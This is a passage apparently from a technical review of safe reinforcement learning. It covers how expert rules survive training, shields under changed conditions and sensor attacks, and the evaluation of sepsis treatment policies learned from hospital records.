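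Some of the evidence suggests that KIM may be safer than the ordinary network. In example runs, the ordinary network steered too sharply and spun off the track, while KIM stayed on it. But the researchers did not report how often each policy lost control. The success rate in Lunar Lander doesn't show whether KIM is safer either, because crashing and running out of fuel both count as failures.

### Whether the knowledge survives training

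The methods differ in how much of the expert's knowledge later training can change:

| Method | Training can change | Training cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| ProLoNets | All weights and thresholds, and the sharpness of each test | None of the expert's rules is fixed |
| Phy-DRL | The learned action | The physics-based controller and any removed connections |
| KIM | The strength of each connection | Which quantities affect which, and fixed factors such as 1 − speed |

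In the Turtlebot example, suppose cutting corners earns more reward and training lowers the first threshold from 0.2 to 0.08 metres. With an object 0.1 metres ahead, the weight on moving forward rises from 0.105 to 0.527. The expert's safety rule is still visible in the network, but the robot will often drive towards the object.

Knowledge about rare dangers may be especially easy to lose. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes how a pretrained policy can get much worse in situations it seldom meets early in fine-tuning. The paper studies pretrained networks, not expert trees, but a ProLoNet has a similar weakness. Its smooth tests are never exactly 0 or 1, so updates from ordinary situations can also change a rule meant for emergencies.

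In the full StarCraft games, Silva and Gombolay undid any update that reduced the agent's chance of winning. This protects a rule only if the rule helps the agent win. Engineers could instead freeze a safety rule's threshold, but training might still cancel the rule's effect by changing the actions that follow its test.

A fixed structure prevents some of these changes, but it also preserves the expert's mistakes. If heading does affect the throttle, for example because of a strong side wind, a network without that connection cannot learn this. The racing car's steering factor prevents a sharp turn at top speed even if an obstacle makes one necessary. In Phy-DRL, the controller stays fixed, but a large learned action can still cancel its effect.

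### Reading and editing a finished policy

Experts can also add knowledge after training if they can read the policy. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, built a network whose units behave like the logical operations AND and OR. Each input runs from −1 (false) to 1 (true). For two inputs with weights of 6, an AND unit calculates

tanh(6x₁ + 6x₂ − 6)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The result is very close to 1 if both inputs are true and very close to −1 if either is false.

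After training, a program removes connections that make little or no difference and rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. It can then translate the network into written rules and back.

In one task, an agent had to open three doors to reach the end of a corridor. One of the resulting rules was to move forward if there was a wall in the top right corner of the agent's view. This works in that corridor, but an expert could see that the rule doesn't depend on whether the way ahead is clear.

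Baugh and colleagues then changed what the agent had to do at the end of the corridor. In one version it had to stop in front of the goal and use its door-opening action, and in the other it had to use that action while standing on the goal. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at both. The researchers edited the written rules by hand and turned them back into networks, which solved both tasks in the fewest possible steps without retraining. They did not measure safety or compare this method with retraining the ordinary network.

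Translation into rules can also introduce errors. Of 32 training runs in the corridor, 26 produced a policy that finished the task, and the program translated 25 of these into usable rules. In the remaining run, rounding made connections of different strengths equal, so the rules sometimes selected two actions at once. In blackjack, translation reduced the share of games won from 42.2% to 40.8%. In a taxi task, the simplified networks failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting positions.

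An edit lasts as long as nobody trains the network again. Baugh and colleagues suggest using edited rules as a starting point for further training, but have not tested this. Further training could change the weights, as it does in a ProLoNet, so engineers would need to translate the network again and check that the edit is still there.

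## Tests under changed conditions and incomplete rules

Baugh and colleagues could adapt their written rules to a changed task because they knew what had changed. A policy in use may face problems that no one has identified, such as a new task, an environment that behaves differently from the model, wrong sensor readings, or a hazard that no expert thought to mention.

### Learning a task and learning to do it safely

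A drone that has learned to fly to many addresses may also reach a new one, but it may fly there less safely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this gap is partly inherent in safety and not just a result of poor training.

Their theory covers linear systems, in which the next state is

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t

where u is the action and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The reward at each step is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, so the controller loses reward for straying from the target and for large actions. The matrix Q sets how much each kind of deviation matters, and this defines the task. For every Q, control theory gives a best controller K_unsafe for ordinary random disturbances and another, K_safe, for the worst disturbances of a limited total size.

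The Lipschitz constant of K, written Lip(K), is the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. A function with a high constant tends to be harder to learn from examples. Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe)

where ‖·‖ is the size of a matrix and α, which is at most 1, measures how well the strongest effects of A, B and R line up. In a one-dimensional system with B and R equal to 1, the fraction is 1/(6a), where a is the share of the state that carries over to the next step. If a is 0.1, the safe controller is at least 1.67 times as sensitive to the task. If a is 0.2, the fraction is 0.83, so the theorem does not settle which controller is more sensitive.

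The proof requires a to be below about 0.26 in this example, which means the system settles quickly by itself. Systems with more dimensions must meet further conditions. In numerical tests, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive even when these conditions did not hold.

Slutzky and colleagues then trained networks to copy teachers that either took precautions or ignored safety. The table gives the average difference between each network's actions and its teacher's. The units vary between settings, so the differences can only be compared within a setting.

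| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Ignores safety | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| | Withstands disturbances | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Language model | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| | Follows safety instructions | 16.5 | 25.9 |

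In the flight experiment, a small network received the quadcopter's position, tilt and speeds, and set the thrust of its four rotors. Each task was a different target position. One teacher ignored safety, another flew around a fixed set of forbidden cubes, and a third had trained against the most harmful pushes of a limited strength. The network copied all three closely on targets it had seen in training. On new targets, its error was 5.8 times as large with the teacher that avoided the cubes, and 7.8 times as large with the teacher trained against pushes, as with the teacher that ignored safety.

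In the language-model experiment, a small Llama 3.2 model learned to copy a teacher, GPT-5.2, that handled customer records in a simulated web browser. The safe version of the teacher had instructions such as telling the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. On new tasks, the small model's error rose by 57% when it learned from the safe teacher and by 7% when it learned from the other version.

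More examples of the same tasks may not close the gap. In the linear system, Slutzky and colleagues also calculated the error of a learner that copies its teacher perfectly on every training task. On new tasks, its error was still 1,266 with the safe teacher, compared with 14 with the other teacher.

These errors measure how far the policy's actions are from the teacher's and do not count crashes or data leaks. A large error could be a harmless detour or a flight into a forbidden cube. The experiments tested only policies that copy the teacher, and a policy that learns from penalties might have a smaller gap.

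Engineers can prevent training on a new task from making a policy less safe on the old one. *SafeAdapt* (2026) takes every state of the original task where some action is unsafe, lists the safe actions there, and limits updates so that the policy keeps choosing from that list. This guarantees safety on the original task but not on the new one.

### New patients

The environment can also change while the task stays the same. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for this case. If p is the chance of a violation before the change and δ is the size of the change, the new chance is at most p + Lδ, where L measures how strongly safety depends on the change. With p at 1%, L at 0.1 and δ at 0.5, the bound is 6%. Engineers seldom know L, so they have to test the policy.

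Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a diabetes simulator to test eight algorithms with cost limits. They trained each policy to recommend insulin doses and meals for one simulated patient, then tested it on nine others, whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently. The goal was to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 80% of the time, with a risk index below 5.

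Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average for the training patients, but none did for new patients. For those seven, time in range fell from 83–89% to 74–78%, and the risk index rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. The eighth algorithm did badly on both groups.

Training on a single patient makes this a severe test, and training on several might have reduced the gap. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and test episodes lasted seven, which may also explain part of the fall. Kwon and colleagues did not test a policy trained without a cost limit, so the results do not show whether the limits made the policies more robust.

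A shield that predicts each patient's glucose recovered part of the loss. It uses recent readings to adapt its predictions to the patient, forecasts up to two hours ahead, and makes the policy less likely to choose actions that would raise glucose too high or lower it below 80 mg/dL. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, it raised time in range under CPO by 13.5 percentage points, to 95%. Gains were smaller for patients without pumps, and their glucose also varied more with some algorithms.

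A second shield with fixed rules often made treatment worse. It responded to high glucose with a large insulin dose, which could push glucose too low. It then recommended food, which pushed glucose up again.

Kwon and colleagues prove that if predicted glucose is at most 10 mg/dL too high with a given probability, an action that passes the 80 mg/dL test keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with at least that probability. The theorem does not cover everything the shield allows. The shield makes actions that fail the test less likely but does not rule them out, and it stops checking predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL to avoid overreacting to noise.

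### A false assumption in the rules

A shield's guarantee depends on its model of the environment. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an assumption in that model becomes false.

In the first task, a pump must run after the water in a mine rises too high and stay off after methane appears, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The experts' model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. In the tests after training, they sometimes occurred together, so the two rules required opposite actions.

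The second task is the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. In the model, oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the tests it fell twice as fast once it reached a certain level.

Georgescu and colleagues built a shield that detects events its assumptions rule out. When one occurs, a program pauses the agent, weakens the false assumption and looks for a new shield that can satisfy the rules. If none exists, the program weakens the rules too. The table compares this repairing shield with other methods, where success means obeying the repaired rules.

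| Method | Mine: success in training | Mine: success after change | Seaquest: success after change | Seaquest: reward in training | Seaquest: reward after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0% | 0% | 0% | 142 | 0 |
| Fixed shield | 100% | 0% | 0% | 224 | 0 |
| CPO | 100% | 1% | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 100% | 1% | 100% | 20 | 22 |
| Repairing shield | 100% | 100% | 100% | 225 | 59 |

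The fixed shield's compliance fell from perfect to zero in the mine, and the shield also failed in Seaquest. Cost limits failed in the mine too. They worked in Seaquest only because the policies had become so cautious that they earned less than a tenth of the shielded policies' reward in training.

The repairing shield restored compliance partly by changing the rules. In the mine, the new rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane, which risks flooding to prevent an explosion. Experts would probably agree with this choice, but they may want to approve such changes before they take effect.

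The structure of a model can also be wrong. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may break its rule if the model is wrong about which events are possible, for example if it omits one.

### Robust shields for an uncertain model

A model estimated from data may be wrong by chance. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield to keep the agent safe under every model that fits the data reasonably well.

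The icy route has a true crash risk of 5%, but there is a 36% chance that 20 test trips will include no crashes. In that case, a shield that estimates the risk from these trips alone puts it at 0 and always allows the icy route, so the average crash rate is five times the 1% limit.

A robust shield instead calculates a range for the risk. With no crashes in 20 trips, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 17%. The shield uses the upper end of this range and allows the icy route on only about 6% of trips. The average reward is 8.09, compared with 8.30 for a shield given the true risk. With 100 crashes in 2,000 trips, the upper end falls to about 6%, and the reward rises to about 8.25.

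For tasks with many steps, the shield gives the policy a risk budget, as ProSh does, but calculates the risk of each action for the worst model in the set. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows stays within the risk limit for all models in the set. If the calculation is exact, the shield also allows every policy that is safe for all these models, though this result requires technical conditions when the shield uses a simplified description of the states.

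The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level in every test. Shields built as if the estimates were correct often fell short when the number of samples was small or moderate, although their policies often earned high rewards.

The robust shields reduced reward substantially when data were scarce, and in a slippery version of Pacman the smallest samples were not enough to build a usable shield. With more data, rewards approached those obtained with a shield built from the true model. The safety figures come from 15 test episodes and three training runs, which are too few to detect a slight excess of risk.

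The set of models covers errors caused by limited data, but not later changes in conditions unless engineers widen it to include them. If the 2,000 trips took place in mild weather and a storm then raises the crash risk to 20%, the true risk lies far outside the range.

### Adaptive shields that learn from experience

Robust shielding needs its data before training starts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that collects the data while the policy learns. Experts state which events can follow each action, but not how likely they are. The method counts how often each event occurs and recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes.

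The shield normally allows an action if the estimated chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps is at least 95%, assuming the worst probabilities in its range. If no action meets that threshold, it allows those whose estimated chance is within one percentage point of the safest action's. On 5% of steps, the program ignores the shield and tries a random action, since otherwise it might never learn that a blocked action is safe.

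Two of the five simulated tasks show the trade-off clearly. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that can lead to an accident. In the gravity task, it must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The figures are averages over 100 runs.

| Method | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
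|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, with penalties | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive shield | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The adaptive shield reduced the reward by almost half at the crossroads and by almost three quarters in the gravity task. Uncertainty about the model caused part of this loss. In the gravity task, a shield given the exact probabilities achieved a reward of 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe.

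The results also depend on settings the engineers choose, such as how far ahead the shield looks. When it looked only 75 steps ahead, the agent at the crossroads took the dangerous road and again had an accident in 40.1% of episodes. In the gravity task, looking 200 steps ahead instead of 6 lowered the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also lowered the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

Despite its name, this shield does not adapt to a changing environment. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the true probabilities stay the same, and the program keeps all its old counts. Suppose a road has had 50 crashes in 1,000 trips and the risk then rises to 20%. After 100 more trips with 20 crashes, a simple average over all 1,100 trips would still be only 6.4%.

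### Wrong and manipulated sensor readings

A policy can also fail because its information about the situation is wrong, though random noise in that information sometimes does little harm. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) tested a simple rule that controls the flow around a cylinder using a single measurement of lift. Adding noise equal to 59% of the measurement's normal variation reduced the rule's benefit by only about 5%. The test measured performance, not safety, and used only eight starting conditions.

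Carefully chosen errors are much more dangerous. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, found that the best policies for many tasks with safety limits become unsafe when an attacker manipulates their observations. One of their attacks looks for false readings that increase the quantity the safety limit restricts, and another looks for readings that increase the policy's reward. The second can work because the best policy is often already at the limit, so making it collect more reward also makes it exceed the limit.

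An engineer who monitors only reward may therefore miss the attack. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who does not need access to the policy. The attacker trains a substitute policy on recordings of the robot's safe behaviour and on practice in a similar environment, finds false readings that would lead the substitute into danger, and feeds those readings to the real robot.

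A shield can allow for ordinary sensor errors by checking each action against several possible states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The vision network outputs a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every position in the set.

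This made unsafe states less likely than with a shield that treated the camera's output as always correct. But if one possible position requires a left turn and another requires a right turn, the shield allows no action, and a person may have to take over.

The set of positions is reliable only if the aircraft encounters the same mix of positions and images as in the calibration data. A new policy can change this mix by steering differently. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) avoid this problem in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* by estimating a separate range of error rates for each position.

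For example, suppose the aircraft is equally likely to be left or right of the line, and the network misclassifies each side between 5% and 20% of the time. If it outputs "left", the probability that the aircraft is on the left is at least 80%. A shield that requires 90% certainty would block any action that is safe only on the left.

This shield improved safety in four simulated tasks. Its guarantee holds only if the real error rates stay within the estimated ranges, and fog might push them outside. The full calculation was too slow for the largest models, and a faster version has no guarantee.

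### Hazards that no rule mentions

Even if nobody foresaw a danger, a system can learn from the first accident. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) record every disastrous pair of state and action in a table, and a shield blocks that action whenever the same state occurs again. Several agents can share the table, so the record of one car's accident could protect a whole fleet.

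The test used a grid where reaching the goal earned a reward of 10 and stepping into lava brought a penalty of 1,000. Lava rarely appeared, but there were about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements. The agents could not see the lava and received only a label for the arrangement they faced.

The agents with a shield never repeated a mistake and learned the best route. Ordinary PPO mostly learned not to move. Ten agents learned the best policy about ten times faster with a shared table than with separate tables. When the goal could be in any of three places, only the agents with a shield learned to reach it.

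The agent must have an accident before it can learn to avoid each new danger. The method also does not generalise, so an agent that has stepped into lava on one square learns nothing about the next. This is a bigger problem in a continuous world, where a car almost never returns to exactly the same state. Shperberg and colleagues also assume that the agent immediately learns which action was at fault, but after a real crash investigators may have to work this out.

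Engineers can also check for unfamiliar conditions before using a policy. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) train several value estimates to be accurate on normal simulator data but to disagree on data from altered simulators. They then apply the estimates to a small set of records from the place where the robot will work. If the estimates disagree too much, the engineers keep the robot out of use and train it in a wider range of simulators.

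This check can reveal a slippery floor without a rule about floors, but only if the records contain signs of the danger. Close agreement shows that conditions look familiar, but the policy may still handle them unsafely.

### Whether guidance made policies more robust

On this evidence, guidance that acts only during training improves behaviour mostly in familiar conditions. In the robot navigation study by He and colleagues, the policy trained without a cost limit even had a slightly higher verified safety rate under sensor errors than one trained with a penalty. The cautious Seaquest policies are an exception, but they lost most of their reward.

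Knowledge of physics does not guarantee robustness either. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) trained driving policies in a learned model of a car and tested them in a more detailed simulator with sudden patches of ice. Building physical structure into the model was not enough to make the policies robust. Giving the policy the model's description of the surface did not always help, because the description was imperfect and the policy could learn to rely on it. The choice of sensor readings also mattered, because policies that received a single number for speed could not distinguish forward motion from sideways sliding.

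Guidance remained more effective when a component kept applying correct constraints to the current situation. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) builds safety constraints into the control of groups of robots. The groups trained with three robots and three or six obstacles, and were then tested with more of both in the same space. As the number of robots grew, the groups with built-in constraints stayed safe, unlike those using competing methods, and in most cases reached their goals more often. This is good evidence that the constraints can handle crowding, but the test did not change how the robots move, as a slippery floor would.

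## Evidence from hospital patient records

Policies for treating patients usually learn from records of past care, because testing doses on patients by trial and error would be unacceptable. This approach, called offline reinforcement learning, puts no one at risk during training, but it doesn't show how patients fare when the finished policy chooses their treatment. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of this kind. Three tested their policies in a trial with patients, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on past records.

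Many of these studies concern sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses for an individual patient are often unclear. The AI Clinician, a well-known policy for this task, learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes how it divides each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states, and suggests a dose of each drug. The policy is small enough to fit in a table and does not need a neural network, but evaluating it raises the same problems as evaluating a neural network policy.

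### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have done under a new policy. A common method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have. The weight of patient i is a product over all the decisions in that patient's record:

w_i = Π (new policy's probability of the recorded action / doctors' probability of it)

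If G_i is the patient's total reward, the policy's score is

Σ w_i G_i / Σ w_i

Suppose 100 patients are in the same recorded state and each needs one decision. Doctors gave 80 of them a low dose, and 60 of these survived. They gave the other 20 a high dose, and 18 survived. Overall survival was 78%. A new policy would choose each dose half the time, so each low-dose patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each high-dose patient a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimated survival rate is

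(60 × 0.625 + 18 × 2.5) / (80 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5) = 82.5%

This estimate can be wrong if the records omit something that affected both the dose and the outcome. Suppose the dose has no effect on survival. Of the 100 patients, 60 are robust and have a 90% chance of survival, while 40 are frail and have a 60% chance. The doctors can see who is frail, although the records do not show it, and they give the high dose to 20 of the robust patients and the low dose to everyone else. On average, 18 of the 20 patients on the high dose survive, as do 60 of the 80 on the low dose (36 robust and 24 frail). These are the same numbers as before, but now every policy would lead to 78% survival. The method would still predict 90% for a policy that always gives the high dose. This problem is called confounding, and collecting more records of the same kind does not solve it.

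Long treatments leave few usable records for evaluating a policy. If the policy recommends a single dose at each decision, a patient's record counts only if the doctors gave the recommended dose every time. With 20 decisions per patient and 80% agreement on each, about 1.2% of records match completely (0.8²⁰). An estimate based on 1,000 patients would then depend on about 12 of them.

Advice that scores well on average can also be poor for some patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a system that finds the 100 most similar cases in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Across 6,928 patients, its advice scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions. For patients whose plausible treatments varied widely, it scored 1.43 points lower.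 That deficit could be due to chance, but compared with the doctors' decisions, the advice did significantly worse for these patients than for others.

### Rare doses and time blocks

Hospital records contain little evidence about treatments that doctors seldom chose. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines ICU-Sepsis, a widely used test, built from hospital records, for sepsis policies. The test has 713 patient states and 25 possible actions, which make 17,825 combinations. Only 2,238 of these appear often enough in the records to show what usually follows, so the designers had to invent the results of the rest.

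By default, ICU-Sepsis assumes that a rare action works like the average of the common actions in the same state. It also offers a setting in which every rare action leads to death. Switching to that setting lowers the survival rate from 78% to 1% for a policy that chooses actions at random, and from 78% to 42% for the doctors' policy.

Alif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range of survival rates. The setting that treats rare actions as fatal gives the lowest possible rate, and the default setting gives the highest, provided that rare actions are no better than common ones. For example, one algorithm has a survival rate of 80.3% when restricted to common actions and a range of 70.5% to 80.2% when unrestricted, so the restricted version is better. But if rare actions could have hidden benefits, the unrestricted version might reach 83.8%, and it would be impossible to tell from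 the records which version is better.

Most comparisons are similarly uncertain. When at least one of the two policies used rare actions, the ranges showed which policy was better in 46.3% of cases if the researchers assumed no hidden benefit, and in 6.6% if they did not. Limiting a policy to doses that doctors commonly give therefore makes it much easier to evaluate, but also rules out any rare dose that would have helped.

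Researchers can also reverse cause and effect when they prepare the records. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 grouped events into regular time blocks. Suppose a patient's glucose rises at 9:00 and a nurse increases the insulin at 9:20. If a block runs from 8:00 to 12:00, a common method matches the insulin change with glucose readings from before 8:00, so the rise at 9:00 looks like a result of the extra insulin instead of the reason for it. In real intensive care records, grouping reversed cause and effect in this way for more than 70% of the pairs of readings and insulin changes within the same block.

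Frost and colleagues used 30 simulated patients with diabetes to test the effects of grouping records into four-hour blocks. Policies trained on the grouped records did worse than the policy that had produced the training data. Off-policy evaluation on the grouped records did not reveal this, and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. The predictions were fairly accurate when the records kept their original timings. The simulator spaced its decisions at random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the size of the error may differ in hospitals.

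### Penalising four hazards

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) added expert rules to the AI Clinician. They used the medical literature and the opinions of expert clinicians to define four hazards, each involving far too much or too little of a drug. The table shows how often each situation arose in the records and how often doctors made the decision the experts considered unsafe.

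| Hazard | Situation | Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | Unsafe decisions by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Blood pressure of 55 or less, and venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.9%) |
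| D | Blood pressure of 75 or more, venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 ml of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Blood pressure here means the average pressure in the arteries, in millimetres of mercury. Venous pressure is measured near the heart and roughly indicates whether the patient has too little or too much fluid.

The original AI Clinician's reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points for every hazardous decision in the training records and retrained the policy. They set the penalty by trial and error. They then counted the hazardous choices that doctors and both versions of the policy made at the same 984,269 decision points.

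| | Hazardous choices | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original policy | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained policy | 18,929 | 1.92% |

Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained policy made 12% fewer hazardous choices than the doctors, but the original policy already made fewer than the doctors. Retraining removed 1,150, or about 6%, of the original policy's hazardous choices.

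This effect is small compared with that in Carmel and Katz's simulator experiments, where penalties removed between 60% and 93% of the labelled mistakes. One possible reason is that the AI Clinician bases its recommendations only on which of its 750 states a patient is in. If a tenth of the patients in one state have a blood pressure below 55, withholding treatment from everyone in that state incurs the 30-point penalty for only those patients. The average penalty is then 3 points, which may be too little to change the recommended dose.

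The situations counted also resulted from the doctors' treatment. If the policy had chosen the doses all along, dangerously low blood pressure might have been more or less common, so the counts cannot show how many hazards its patients would have faced.

### Why scores of 90 and 99.5 are not comparable

Off-policy evaluation gave the original policy a score of 99.5, the retrained policy 90 and the doctors 0. Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalties improved safety without much loss of performance. However, the original policy's score uses a reward that counts only survival, while the retrained policy's score uses one that also includes the penalties.

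If the two policies saved exactly the same patients but the retrained policy incurred an average of 0.3 penalties per patient, the retrained policy would still score 9 points lower. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward was bound to lower the score. To find out whether the penalties affected survival, they would have to score both policies with the original reward, and confounding could bias even that estimate.

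### When doctors disagree with the experts' rule

In 53.7% of the cases where hazard A could arise, doctors' decisions met its definition by leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated. Two kinds of expert knowledge therefore conflict here, the doctors' decisions and the rule that forbids this hazard. A policy that copied the doctors would break the rule in more than half of these cases.

Some of these decisions may have been mistakes, due to time pressure or understaffing, for example. But doctors were more likely to withhold treatment from patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, a substance that often builds up when organs get too little oxygen. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

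Other patients were probably near the end of life, and their doctors may have decided against further treatment. The researchers tried to exclude such patients but expect some remained. There is also no agreed threshold for low blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison with several. The original policy still made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors for every hazard except C, where the difference was not statistically significant.

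A similar problem affects hazard B. Patients with certain kinds of bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure, so a doctor may have a good reason to give them a high dose of vasopressor.

The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If the doctors made mistakes, the penalty trains the policy to avoid them. If the patients were well enough to go without treatment, it trains the policy to give them drugs they do not need, and the retrained policy did recommend low doses of vasopressor more often. Records of dying patients also distort training, because these patients received little treatment and then died, which makes withholding treatment look more dangerous than it is.

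Festor and colleagues did not compare what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions, so the study cannot settle the question. Doctors could investigate it by reading the full notes for a random sample of the 15,630 decisions and judging how many were mistakes.

### Using doctors' choices in milder cases

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment*, used doctors' recorded decisions as the expert knowledge. Their neural network estimates the value of each dose from the immediate reward and the value of the next decision. The network normally picks that next decision using its own estimates, but for patients who score below 5 on SOFA, a scale of organ failure from 0 to 24, training uses the doctor's actual decision. Wu and colleagues chose this group because earlier research had found that, in mild cases,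 survival was higher when a policy was closer to what doctors did.

This approach conflicts with the rule for hazard A. The doctors who broke that rule tended to be treating patients with low SOFA scores, the group in which Wu and colleagues trust doctors most. An engineer who combined both methods would teach the policy to copy some of the decisions it is penalised for.

| | Estimated return | Estimated survival |
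|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 14.11 | 83.26% |
| Network without doctors' guidance | 23.08 | 97.49% |
| Network with doctors' guidance | 23.63 | 97.81% |

The guidance added only 0.32 percentage points, and almost all of the apparent improvement over doctors was there without it. In records of 1,500 patients from another database, the guidance added 1.21 points, raising estimated survival from 94.62% to 95.83%.

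No patient was treated under this policy, so 97.81% is an estimated survival rate. Wu and colleagues first estimated the policy's return by combining importance weights with a model, then looked up what proportion of patients with a similar return had survived under their doctors' care. But a high return in the records often belongs to a patient who was never very ill, and a policy with a high estimated return does not change how ill its patients are at the start.

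The conversion from return to survival also varied with the measurements used. One network with 37 measurements had an estimated return of 20.20 and an estimated survival rate of 93.59%. Another, with 45 measurements, had a higher estimated return of 20.37 but a lower estimated survival rate of 88.29%. This difference in survival of more than 5 points is far larger than the gain from the doctors' guidance. Wu and colleagues ran each algorithm 30 times and got consistent results, but repeated runs do not correct a bias in how they estimated survival.

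The guided network recommended lower doses of vasopressor than an older network without guidance, but higher doses than doctors gave. The lower doses may make it safer than the older network, but the study did not count hazardous decisions the way Festor and colleagues did.

### Rewards that cover more than survival

A reward based only on survival is the same for a patient who recovers fully and one who leaves hospital with lasting organ damage. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, therefore used discharge summaries, in which doctors describe how a patient responded to treatment and recovered.

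A language model gave each summary a score from 1, for a rapid and possibly preventable death, to 5, for a good recovery. It also rated from 0 to 1 how much the summary revealed about sepsis treatment. A second network then learned a reward by comparing pairs of patients. The weight of each pair is

difference in scores × relevance of one summary × relevance of the other

If the scores are 5 and 2 and the relevance ratings are 0.9 and 0.5, the weight is 3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35. With scores of 5 and 4, the weight would be 0.45, so clear differences between patients have more influence on the reward.

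In records from 25,370 intensive care stays, the resulting policies were associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support, while estimated mortality was similar to that of policies trained on ordinary outcome rewards. These results still come from past records, and the doctors who wrote the summaries knew how each case had ended, which may have influenced how they described the treatment. Unlike the penalties in the AI Clinician, a score for a whole stay does not identify which dose was a mistake.

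*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety separate from the main reward. It uses patient records to build a simulator that measures the benefit of treatment by changes in organ failure, and safety by lactate levels. This avoids the problem with the AI Clinician's scores, which combined survival and penalties in a single number. However, a simulator built from patient records can also reproduce their confounding.

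### Whether doctors stop unsafe advice

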